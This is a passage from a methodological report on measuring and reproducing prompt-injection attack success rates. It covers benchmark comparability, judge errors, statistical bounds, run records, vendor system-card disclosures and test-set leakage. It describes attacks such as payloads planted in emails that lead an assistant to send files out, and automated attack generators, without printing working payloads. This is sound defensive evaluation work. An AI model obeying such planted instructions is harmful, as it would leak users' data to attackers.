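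By July 2026 the published figures were far lower. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These two rates can reasonably be compared because they come from the same benchmark with the same attempt limit. Comparing the 2.0% with Opus 4.5's 33.6% at ten attempts does not show that Opus 5 is seventeen times safer, because the two benchmarks use different attacks.

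### Single messages and whole conversations

An attacker who can reply to a refusal works under different conditions from one who can send only a single message. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models under both conditions for Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations where attackers adapted their wording over several turns. Cisco says all the models faced the same harness and prompt banks.

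| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 had a clearly lower attack success rate than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but a higher one in conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, with the conversation rate higher for five and lower for three. The two Grok rows are the same model with one setting changed, so a rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" means little without that setting.

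The downward gaps are odd because an attacker with several turns could always stop after the first, so extra turns can't by themselves make an attack less likely to succeed. Nova 2 Lite's fall from 34% to 8% suggests that the two sets of attacks differ in more than length. The single prompts may include templates that happen to work well on Amazon's models, or the gap may come from counting each attack in a conversation separately, since a conversation contains almost five on average. The results are good evidence that neither rate can substitute for the other, but weaker evidence about how much an attacker gains from each extra turn.

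Conley and Chang sent their prompts directly to the models, without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. They didn't plant instructions in an agent's data, so the percentages are weak evidence about the email assistant. Cisco also sells a product for defending AI systems, so it benefits from the finding that no model is safe under repeated attack, though other researchers have found similar weaknesses.

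### When the success check is wrong

Suppose two teams agree on the goals, conditions and number of attempts. Their rates can still mislead if the success check makes mistakes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly records as successes. If a is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to measure with one attempt per goal is

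TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The success check is right 80% of the time on both, but it makes different mistakes on each. In 100 attacks on the first system, the check correctly counts 45 of the 50 successes and wrongly counts 15 of the 50 failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second system, it correctly counts 38 successes and wrongly adds 8 failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the check, so knowing that a check is equally accurate on two systems isn't enough to make their measured rates comparable.

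Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two checks often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones because the responses were unusual in form, while such errors were rare on other models. In another of their results, a rule-based check gave a jailbreak a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A check that used ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. At least one of these checks must be badly wrong about at least one of the models.

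False positives matter more as systems improve. If a check recognises every real success but also flags 2% of failures, a defence that cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the measured rate only from about 3% to 2.1%, so a tenfold improvement looks modest. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a check wrongly flags one safe response in 200, and its errors are independent, it will mark 39% of safe scenarios as broken over 100 attempts. A fixed program like AgentDojo's repeats the same mistake on the same outcome, so it is less prone to accumulate errors in this way than a language model whose verdict varies.

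For its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic chose a success check that it says misses almost no real successes but sometimes reports false ones. The check is a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Erring in this direction is sensible for a developer deciding whether its own product is safe enough, but less suitable for ranking models, because one model's harmless behaviour may trigger more false alarms than another's.

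The same test shows that the comparison also depends on the denominator. Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number each model encountered, since some models never reach the page that contains the attack. Dividing by all the planted attacks would have made a model look more resistant when it had only failed to reach them. But with Anthropic's method, two models may be scored on different subsets of the attacks, and the more capable one may have reached harder ones.

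If a team knows the check's error rates, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

For the first system in the example, that is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. To find the error rates, people have to label a sample of each system's outcomes by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a check's performance for each system and each attack method, and say that studies rarely do. Conley and Chang used the verdicts in Cisco's data without correcting them and reported no error rates by model, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between any two of their models comes from errors in the check.

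### Chance, and what zero successes can show

Even if the check for attack success makes no errors, the measured rate still varies by chance. For a measured rate p from n independent trials, the approximate 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side. With 2,006 prompts per model, the largest margin among Conley and Chang's single-turn rates is about 2.1 percentage points. The rates for Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%) are too close to rank the two models.

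Independence matters for the multi-turn rates because each model faced about 466 attacks on average but in only about 97 conversations, and attacks within one conversation presumably tend to succeed or fail together. Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn rate of 16.20%, about five points above Opus 4.5. If all 466 attacks were independent, the margin on that difference would be about 4.4 points, and the newer model would look worse. If each conversation supplied only one independent result, the margin would be nearly 10 points, and the difference could easily be chance. The true margin is probably between these two values.

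When no attack succeeds, the usual margin of error shrinks to zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A better method is to find the highest true rate that could plausibly produce no successes. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n. Zero successes in 30 trials are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and a team that wants to rule out a rate above 1% needs about 300 trials without a success.

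The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5, running as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The result is strong, but if the scenarios were independent, the true rate for scenarios like these could be as high as 2.3%. Even at a much lower rate, a browser agent that reads thousands of hostile pages could fail many times.

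A zero success rate deserves much less confidence when it comes from fewer scenarios. With extended thinking on, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's computer-use test, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. All the other 200-attempt rates in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, such as 14.3%, 28.6% and 85.7%, so it probably had just 14 scenarios. If so, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 19%, slightly lower than the rule of three gives. Pooling the attempts into 2,800 failed attacks wouldn't justify a tighter bound, since they all come from the same 14 scenarios. After this result, Anthropic promised stronger attacks, which may partly explain why Opus 4.6 later did so much worse when it operated a graphical interface.

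Another apparent result in the same table is probably noise. For Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the added safeguards cut the one-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. If there were 14 scenarios, that rise is a single scenario, from 12 to 13, which is too small a difference to show that the safeguards helped the attacker.

Chance is the smaller worry for the invented company. If its 30% and 5% each came from 40 independent goals, successful attacks fell from 12 to 2, and the margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 16 points. The assistant almost certainly resists those payloads better. A larger sample of the same payloads would make the company surer of that, but would not show how well the assistant resists payloads that attackers have written since.

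### When a team doesn't need a rate

Much red teaming does not need comparable results. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to tests whose results someone wants to compare as measurements. A tester who is only looking for faults can use whatever works, change method halfway through and stop at the first success, because a fault found this way is still real.

Those findings can mislead when treated as a trend. If the security team found nine ways to steal a file last quarter and four this quarter, the assistant may have improved, or the team may have had two fewer testers.

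## What must be recorded for another team to reproduce a result

Suppose the company with the email assistant gives its suite to a subsidiary, which measures an attack success rate of 18% where the company measured 30%. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what the subsidiary was trying to reproduce. If it reran the same files in the same harness on the same model, it should have got close to 30%, and someone should look for the setting that differs. If it rebuilt the cases in its own harness, that may have caused the gap. If it wrote new cases, it had no reason to expect 30%, and could at most confirm a conclusion, such as that the new filter helps.

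Confirming a conclusion with new cases is the hardest of these and probably the most useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on six sets of injection tests. Sonnet 5 did better on all six, although Anthropic warns that two of the comparisons are unfair to Sonnet 4.6 because attackers had practised on it.

Other conclusions change when the test cases change. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, the larger model, Mythos 5, resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5, with attack success rates of 2.6% and 5.9% within 15 attempts, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Schneier. In Anthropic's browser test, with no added safeguards, the ranking reversed, with 29.7% of attempts succeeding against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. A team that ran only one of these suites could reproduce its ranking and still predict the wrong ranking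 on the other.

### AgentDojo in two harnesses

Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has its own version of AgentDojo. The documentation for this version compares its results for two models with those on the leaderboard kept by Debenedetti and colleagues. Both sets of results use the "important instructions" attack, in which the payload is worded as taking priority over whatever the agent was told before.

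| Model and measure | AgentDojo leaderboard | Inspect version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024): user tasks solved, no attack | 69.07% | 68.8% ± 4.8% |
| GPT-4o: user tasks solved under attack | 50.08% | 49.4% ± 1.6% |
| GPT-4o: attack success rate | 47.69% | 31.4% ± 1.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: user tasks solved, no attack | 88.66% | 83.3% ± 3.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: user tasks solved under attack | 77.27% | 71.9% ± 1.5% |
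| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: attack success rate | 7.31% | 8.5% ± 0.9% |

GPT-4o completed ordinary tasks equally well in both harnesses, but its attack success rate was a third lower in Inspect. A team that checked its rebuilt version only by whether the agent still finished its tasks would have missed this difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack success rate barely changed in Inspect, but the share of tasks it solved fell by about five points. Claude was the more resistant model in both harnesses, but the gap between the models shrank from 40 points to 23 in Inspect.

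Inspect's documentation lists three adaptations of AgentDojo. Inspect fixes every task at version 1.2.1 and can't run older versions, leaves out AgentDojo's example defences, and uses its own code to run the agent and handle tool calls. The leaderboard rows exclude Workspace Plus, an enlarged office environment that CAISI added under its earlier name. Inspect includes Workspace Plus by default, but its documentation doesn't specify whether its published rows do. The leaderboard's GPT-4o result is from June 2024, and Inspect's is from June 2025.

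Some arithmetic on the percentages suggests another difference. All the leaderboard's figures under attack fit the 629 cases of the 2024 release: 300 successes out of 629 is 47.69%, and 46 is 7.31%. But the Inspect documentation lists 14 attacker goals for the ordinary workspace, where the 2024 release had 6, and 20 Slack tasks instead of 21. Without Workspace Plus, that makes

40 × 14 + 20 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 944 cases.

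If the ± values are standard errors, they are consistent with 944 cases but not with 629, which would have given about ± 1.9% for GPT-4o's attack success rate. The rates without an attack are also consistent with 96 user tasks, the number Inspect has without Workspace Plus. So the two harnesses apparently ran different sets of cases, with Inspect's about 50% larger.

The extra cases may explain part of GPT-4o's lower rate, but so may the agent code, the revised tasks or a change in the hosted model. An attack success rate of 31.4% on 944 cases is 296 successes, almost the same number as on the leaderboard. If GPT-4o had behaved identically on the old cases and resisted every new one, its rate would have fallen by about this much. But if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also behaved identically on the old cases, it would have had to fail about 34 of the 320 new ones, a higher share than it failed on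 the leaderboard. It would be odd for GPT-4o, the weaker model, to resist all of them. The documentation doesn't attribute the gap to any of these possible causes, and separating them would take runs that change one thing at a time.

### The run record

The run record stores everything that was held fixed in one test run. For the email assistant, it would need at least the following.

| Item to record | How a change could move the attack success rate |
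|---|---|
| Suite and case versions | New goals that the assistant already resists lower the rate, though the assistant is the same |
| Payload generator, including its attacking model and the systems it practised on | A generator tuned on the system under test finds more successes than one tuned on other systems |
| Harness and its version | If the harness cuts off long emails, it may cut off the payload too, and the attack fails |
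| Exact model version | A general product name can refer to a different model next month |
| System prompt, in full | A line about distrusting email can lower the rate, and deleting it can raise the rate again |
| Tools, with their descriptions and permissions | If the assistant can't write to outside addresses, it can't email the file out |
| Defences, with versions, thresholds and what follows an alarm | A filter that deletes a flagged email stops more attacks than one that only warns the model |
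| Sampling settings, such as randomness, reasoning effort and length limits | A short limit may stop the assistant before it reaches the planted message |
| Attempts, the stopping rule and the treatment of errors | More attempts raise the rate, and counting crashes as failed attacks lowers it |
| Success check, with any judge model and its prompt | A check that accepts a draft as a success finds more successes than one that needs a sent email |
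| Raw transcripts | Storing them doesn't move the rate, but lets someone recalculate it later |

Short descriptions of these items aren't enough. For example, "safeguards on" would describe two different sets of results that Anthropic published for Opus 4.8 in its browser test. With safeguards on, the Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026 gave an attack success rate of 0.5% with thinking on and zero with thinking off, according to VentureBeat. The Sonnet 5 card, published a month later, gives 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in both settings. Both cards give 31.5% with thinking on and safeguards off. Anthropic had introduced new browser safeguards between the two cards, which is presumably why only the figures with safeguards on changed.

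Reasoning settings are also easy to leave out, and their effect is hard to predict. In coding tasks with no safeguards, turning thinking on lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser test it raised the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%.

A team that uses a payload generator also needs to record which models were used to improve its attacks. Anthropic improved the attack tool Shade by running it against one set of models, then used it to test newer ones. The first set included Sonnet 4.6 but not Sonnet 5, so Anthropic marks Sonnet 4.6's 12.71% in coding tasks as not directly comparable with Sonnet 5's 0.31%. A reader with only the percentages and the tool's name would credit the whole improvement to the model.

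### Hashes and manifests

Most of the record can be a manifest, which lists the files and settings that make up a case or a run, usually with their hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the planted email changes its hash completely, and for a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The subsidiary could recompute the hashes before its first run to check whether it had the company's files.

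*LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) is a benchmark that compares 11 tools for shortening the logs of failed software builds before a language model diagnoses the failure. It doesn't test prompt injection, but the packaging would be much the same for a suite that does. Each release has a "protocol lock", a file of hashes covering all 35 cases, 3 prompts, 4 scoring programs, 10 data formats and 10 of the tools. Three automatic checks block the release if a locked file no longer matches its hash. Every new result also stores a hash of the configuration that produced it, so that results left over from an older configuration are detected.

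Notes are still needed alongside the lock. Oin normally fed the logs to one summarising model 500 lines at a time, but three cases overflowed the model's input, so he used 100 lines for those and recorded this with each case. Another team using 500 lines throughout would have failed on those three cases.

In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) package web and coding tasks from three existing benchmarks. They insist that identifying a run requires its "driver" (whatever chooses the actions) and its operating setting, such as normal or heavy load, as well as its task. For each run they keep a freeze record with the hash of the task manifest, the driver and model, the hash of the prompt template, the exact software environment, the version of the success check and the rule for choosing random seeds.

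The record also includes the version of the action parser, the code that turns a model's text into a tool call. This version would be easy to forget. If a new parser rejects a badly formed "send" command that the old one accepted, the attack fails even though the model did not resist it.

The load on a system can change which method does better. Zhong and colleagues compared two ways of managing a batch of web tasks. One discards invalid results, and the other adjusts how many tasks run at once. In all 12 comparisons they could make, the first did better under normal conditions and the second did better under load. If the load weren't recorded, another team could reproduce everything else and reach the opposite conclusion.

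The release from Zhong and colleagues also has a gate for results that may support a published claim. It rejects runs with an incomplete trace, no final verdict or a missing manifest. Of 2,114 results, it admitted 930 and excluded 1,184. Zhong and colleagues hadn't marked 913 of the excluded results for use in the paper, and the other 271 were stress tests without the required labels. Publishing these counts is much better than silently dropping the runs, but a reader still has to trust whoever did the marking.

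A hash can prove that two teams used the same success check, but not that the check works. Zhong and colleagues tested their coding check on five known correct solutions, which all passed, and five empty ones, which all failed. An injection suite could do the same with two scripted agents, one that always obeys the payload and one that always ignores it. The harness should report 100% for the first and zero for the second, and both results belong in the run record. Hashing reference answers also preserves any mistakes in them. Oin had Claude Opus 4.7 draft the reference answers for his cases and checked them alone, so any error he missed is still in the hashed version.

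### Models that change or disappear

A team can hash the model file of an open-weight model it runs on its own machines, but with a hosted model it gets only a name and has to trust the supplier about what that name refers to.

Even an exact model name doesn't guarantee the same output. Oin used a dated version of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and set the randomness to zero, but the model still answered differently from run to run. He found that average scores were stable to within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and he considers the overall ranking robust. But his top three tools are only 0.006 apart, so their order could easily change on a rerun. A team can at least measure this variation by running its whole suite several times on the same day and storing every result.

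Suppliers also update models after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Suppliers can also withdraw models at short notice. Anthropic had to leave Mythos 5 and Fable 5 out of a prompt-injection contest in June 2026 because it had withdrawn both after a US export-control directive. Even with both models available, nobody could repeat that contest exactly, because the attacks came from people competing for prizes over one week.

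Stored transcripts let a team rescore an experiment after the model is gone. Suppose an engineer discovers that the invented company's check missed files pasted into the body of a message. The team can fix the check and rescore every stored run. It can also change how it scores drafts that the assistant never sent, or count how often the assistant opened the planted email. But it can't find out what the old model would have done with a new payload or a different system prompt.

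Rescoring requires the actual text. Zhong and colleagues remove passwords, browser sessions and unredacted logs from their public release, and replace some of this material with hashes. This is sensible, but a hash of an email only lets someone check whether they have the same email. The company would need to keep a full copy internally and decide separately who may read it.

### Documenting the suite itself

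The suite needs its own documentation, separate from the record of each run. This documentation changes less often and covers the suite's purpose, threat model, sources of cases, known faults, exclusions and licence.

The statement of purpose should include the conclusions that the results can't support. Oin, for example, tells readers not to extend his findings beyond the diagnosis of a single failed build. The company might write that its suite is for deciding whether to release a new version of the email assistant, and that nobody should use it to rank suppliers.

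The assumed threat is what the attacker knows, controls and is allowed to repeat. Anthropic calls the threat in its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The attacker can optimise against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic says real attackers typically have neither advantage.

The documentation should name the systems the attacks were developed against. For Gray Swan's newer benchmark, those include Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both targets in the competition that supplied the attacks.

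A report must state the rule for excluding runs as well as the number excluded. Oin lists 20 runs that failed for technical reasons and keeps them in the average with a score of zero. This counts against the tool under test in his benchmark, but in an injection suite that measures attack success, the same rule would favour the assistant.

The licence should state whether another team may run the cases, change them, pass them on or train a model on them. A suite built from several public collections may have several sets of terms.

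A team can build on existing formats to record all this. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018; final version 2021) is a questionnaire about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. It works well for recording a suite's purpose, origin and known faults, but a harness can't check its prose answers. Croissant, which reached version 1.0 in 2024, is a machine-readable format from the industry consortium MLCommons. It describes a dataset's files, fields and licence, and can hold a hash for each file. Neither has standard entries for an attacker's knowledge, goals or number of attempts, so a team has to add them for an injection suite.

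NIST's voluntary guidance is closer to the run record. Its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, opened for comment in January 2026, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A short datasheet for people, a Croissant file for the harness and a run record for each result would cover most of what the invented company's subsidiary needs.

### What a reader can recover from the system cards

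Developers publish system cards to describe how they tested a new model. VentureBeat compared the injection results that four developers had published by spring 2026, and found that they followed no common standard and that no two disclosures were alike. Later cards contain more information. The table checks the injection sections of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra against the run record.

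| Item | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Suite and cases | Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios; 40 coding, 14 computer-use and 129 browser scenarios | Gray Swan benchmark with 1,810 attacks; no number of cases for the internal tests |
| Payload generator | Contest entrants, professional testers, and Shade with no version number | Contest entrants, and OpenAI's own attacking model, GPT-Red |
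| Harness | Not described | Not described |
| Model version | Final version, unless stated otherwise | A checkpoint with safeguards enabled, for the Gray Swan test |
| System prompt and tools | Kinds of task only | Kinds of task only |
| Defences | Results with and without safeguards for three kinds of task | On for Astra in the Gray Swan test; not stated for the internal tests |
| Sampling settings | Thinking on or off; no randomness setting | Not stated |
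| Attempts | Given for each benchmark, from 1 to 200 | 1, 10 and 15 for Gray Swan; an average per query for the internal tests |
| Success check | A program, for the browser test; otherwise not described | Not described |
| Transcripts | None | None |

Nobody could rerun Anthropic's or OpenAI's tests from this information. Anthropic gives enough detail for a reader to work out what most of its percentages mean and which ones not to compare. It also cites a published paper on the competition behind the Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI reports little beyond a result for its internal tests.

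The "defender success rate" for indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an attack success rate of 3.77% for Sol in the same kind of test. The two Sol figures add up to exactly 100%, so they are almost certainly the same result, reported once as the share of attacks that failed and once as the share that succeeded. The attacks came from GPT-Red, which seems to be a strong attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios on an internal copy of a published test arena, compared with 13% for human testers. Outsiders can't check Astra's 99.79% without GPT-Red or a saved set of its attacks.

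Developers have good reasons to withhold working payloads. According to the documentation for Inspect's AgentDojo, the US and UK institutes have jointly developed better attacks, which they haven't released either. But developers could publish the number of scenarios, the success check and the reasoning setting without helping an attacker much. OpenAI keeps a dated change log on its card, which more developers should copy. In September it used the log to correct health results from a misconfigured test.

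Anthropic and OpenAI both report a Gray Swan benchmark result for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, but the published details aren't enough to explain why the results differ. Anthropic's July card for Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier, gives 20.0%, and OpenAI's card gives 27.0%. OpenAI drew its 1,810 attacks from contests in the first and second quarters of 2026, whereas the version in Anthropic's June card had 1,130 attacks from the first quarter. OpenAI may also have tested a later version of Sol. In June, Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included, while OpenAI doesn't state which safeguards Sol had. Any of these differences could account for the seven-point gap. The two results for Sol suggest that OpenAI's version of the test was harder, so a buyer may not be able to compare Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's card directly with Opus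 5's 2.0% in Anthropic's.

Google had published the least by spring 2026. According to VentureBeat, the company claimed that Gemini 3 resists injections better but gave no figure, so there was nothing to reproduce. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card even for the model's architecture and training data. VentureBeat's comparison doesn't cover Google's newer models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, whose card was updated on 13 October 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The 2025 paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* is a better source on method, with separate sections on attack design, the dataset, the metrics and the data-theft scenarios, but it describes tests of an earlier Gemini.

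## Four ways a test set leaks

A suite complete enough for another team to run can also leak, meaning that test material spreads to where it distorts results or helps attackers. The four main kinds of leak need different remedies.

| Leak | Sign | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into a model's training data | The model can complete test text it should never have seen, or resists published cases much better than new ones | The score overstates how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks | Mark the files so that developers can exclude them, and keep some cases hidden |
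| Into the training or tuning of a defence | A filter does much worse on attacks from a source it has never met | The team ships a filter that mostly recognises its own test | Keep similar cases on the same side of the split, and choose settings on other data |
| Into the test run | Transcripts show the agent opening the suite's files or scoring code | The agent can avoid the planted message because it knows which one it is | Keep goals, payload lists and success checks where the agent can't reach them |
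| Outward to attackers | Payloads from the suite turn up in live traffic | Someone uses them to steal real files | Repair the fault before sharing the case, and limit the copies |

The outward leak can make a product more dangerous to use without changing the attack success rate. The other three usually make a system look safer than it is.

### Into a model's training data

Suppose the company with the email assistant publishes its suite for other firms to use. A web crawler copies the page, and a model supplier, with no intent to cheat, includes that copy in the training text for its next model. If the supplier also trains on its customers' prompts, the cases can enter the training text when a firm runs the suite through the supplier's service.

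The effect of a leaked injection is harder to predict than that of a leaked quiz question, where the model may memorise the answer. Training on a page that labels the payload as an attack may help the model recognise it, but training on a transcript in which an agent follows the payload might teach the model to do the same.

In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect a leak by creating one on purpose. They paired each of four open models with each of two benchmarks. For each pair, they chose 600 questions that the model got wrong and seemed not to have seen, then trained it on 300 of them. They then tested whether each detection method could identify those 300.

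The most reliable method is to prompt the model to write out the answer options, then compare them with the originals. Its F1 score was 82% to 88% on one benchmark and 96% to 100% on the other. A method that needs less compute checks whether the model can still answer when given only the last seven words of the question. Its F1 score was between 51% and 71%. Since half the questions had leaked, flagging all 600 would have scored 67%, and the second method did worse than that in four of its eight trials.

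A security team could adapt the better method by showing a model the first half of a planted email and checking whether it writes the rest. This would probably work less well, because Hidayat and colleagues trained on the leaked questions ten times, whereas a model might see a suite on the web only once in training. A model can also complete a payload made of stock phrases without having seen it.

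### Canary strings, hidden cases and encrypted files

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random identifier, that the owner of a test set puts in every file. To keep tests out of the training data, a developer can search for the string and drop the files that contain it. After training, anyone can ask the model to complete the string. If the model succeeds, the training data almost certainly contained the string.

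A marker string works only if the developer looks for it and nobody has separated it from the cases. Someone who pastes a payload into a blog post will probably omit it. A model may therefore have seen the payloads even if it can't complete the string. It may also be able to complete the string only because it was trained on an article about it.

If an injection suite puts the marker in the planted email itself, a filter could get a perfect score by blocking every email that contains it. The company should store the marker beside the case and have the harness remove it from anything the assistant reads. The harness should then add the marker to the transcripts, which would otherwise contain unmarked payloads.

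Another precaution is to publish only part of the test. MLCommons, the consortium behind the Croissant format, does this with AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, and MLCommons keeps another hidden for the official grade. A model that does much better on the practice prompts has probably been tuned to them.

A small gap is weaker evidence, because a model tuned on one portion will also do well on the other if the same people wrote both with the same techniques. That model may still fail against other people's attacks. Outsiders can't check a hidden portion for mistakes, and a supplier that hosts the model receives every hidden prompt during the test.

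Encrypting the files stops an ordinary crawler from reading them, even if the owner prints the password on the same page. A person can still decrypt the files and post a readable copy. The harness also has to decrypt the cases before a run, so the payloads appear unencrypted in its logs and perhaps on the machine where the agent is working.

### Into the training or tuning of a defence

Developers usually train a filter on some collections of attacks and test it on others. This tests the filter on new prompts only if the collections don't share any, and many reuse prompts from a few older sources.

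Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, checked for this before testing a new detector. The detector uses a guard model, a separate model that screens text before the assistant acts on it, and reads the guard's internal state instead of waiting for a written verdict.

Narendra audited 14 datasets in two pools, one for direct attacks and one for indirect attacks. Many of his "direct" attacks are harmful requests, which are closer to jailbreaks than to injections. He compared each dataset with a training pool of the other datasets of its kind (attack or harmless) and measured two sorts of overlap.

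He measured shared wording by counting the prompts that had a sequence of 7 or 13 words in common with the training pool. To measure shared meaning, he used a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, then found its nearest neighbour in the pool. On this scale, which has a maximum of 1, a similarity of 0.85 indicates a close paraphrase and 0.70 a looser match in topic. The table gives the percentage of prompts that matched. The harmless datasets appear in both pools, so they have two figures, with the direct pool first.

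| Dataset | 7-word match | 13-word match | Similarity of 0.70 or more | Similarity of 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART (direct attacks) | 4.73 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| OR-Bench-Toxic (direct) | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| BeaverTails (direct) | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Do-Not-Answer (direct) | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Yanismiraoui (direct) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| mosscap (direct) | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
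| XPIA, BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo (indirect), each | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Enron emails (harmless) | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SoftAge (harmless) | 1.20 / 1.10 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 10k_prompts (harmless) | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 1.93 / 0.50 | 0.27 / 0.00 |
| dolly15k (harmless) | 0.47 / 0.30 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 3.33 / 0.40 | 0.87 / 0.00 |

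These figures are low partly because Narendra left out datasets with higher ones. He started with more than 30 datasets and set a limit of 5% for both 13-word matches and close paraphrases. AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests, had close paraphrases for about 15% of its prompts, and HarmBench for about 10%, so he excluded both. A team that assembled a suite from popular public collections without checking could easily include them.

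The 13-word measure catches copying but misses a copy with one word changed in every dozen. It also can't match a prompt shorter than 13 words, so a score of zero means little for a collection of short prompts. The 7-word measure catches shorter borrowings but also picks up ordinary phrases, so AART's 4.73% could come from a shared template or from common English.

Nearest-neighbour similarity can find rewordings, but it compares whole texts, and the payload in an indirect injection may be one sentence in a long email. It could miss the same payload planted in two unrelated emails, or flag two different payloads as duplicates because they appear in the same email. The row of zeros for indirect attacks may therefore hide repeated payloads. None of the measures compares techniques either, and He and colleagues' experiments suggest that a defence can learn a narrow set of techniques from thousands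 of different wordings.

The match rate also depends on how much text is compared. The harmless datasets are the same in both pools, yet 3.33% of dolly15k's prompts had a loose match in one and 0.40% in the other. Narendra doesn't explain this, but a smaller sample would produce fewer matches.

The audit compares the datasets with one another, not with the guard models' training data. A guard's verdict beat Narendra's detector in only one of eight comparisons, when WildGuard screened direct attacks. WildGuard's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on attacks and on harmless text) was 80.0%, and the detector's was 77.4%. Narendra points out that WildGuard's training data was closely related. A leak that the audit did not check for may explain this result.

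A team can measure how much overlap between datasets inflates its filter's score instead of rejecting those datasets. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, divide 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks into five parts, train their detector on four and test it on the fifth, then rotate. They do this once with prompts assigned at random and once with near-duplicates kept in the same part, and call the gap between the two F1 scores the "leakage premium". They also hold out one whole benchmark at a time for testing, and their detector does much worse than average on one built around role-play.

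Test data can also leak through a filter's settings. A filter blocks emails that score above a threshold, and choosing that threshold on the test cases makes the result look better. Goehausen and Sousa use one threshold for all 16 benchmarks in their headline result. But when they compare their detector with competitors', they pick a threshold on the same prompts they then score, and they acknowledge that this slightly overstates their result.

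One of their other checks can't detect a leak. They shuffle the correct answers, score the detector's existing verdicts against the shuffled list, and treat a chance-level result as evidence against a leak. But a detector that had memorised every answer would also score at chance. For the check to work, they would have to retrain the detector on the shuffled answers, which they mention as an option but leave out of the routine version.

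### Why scores leak even when nobody reads the cases

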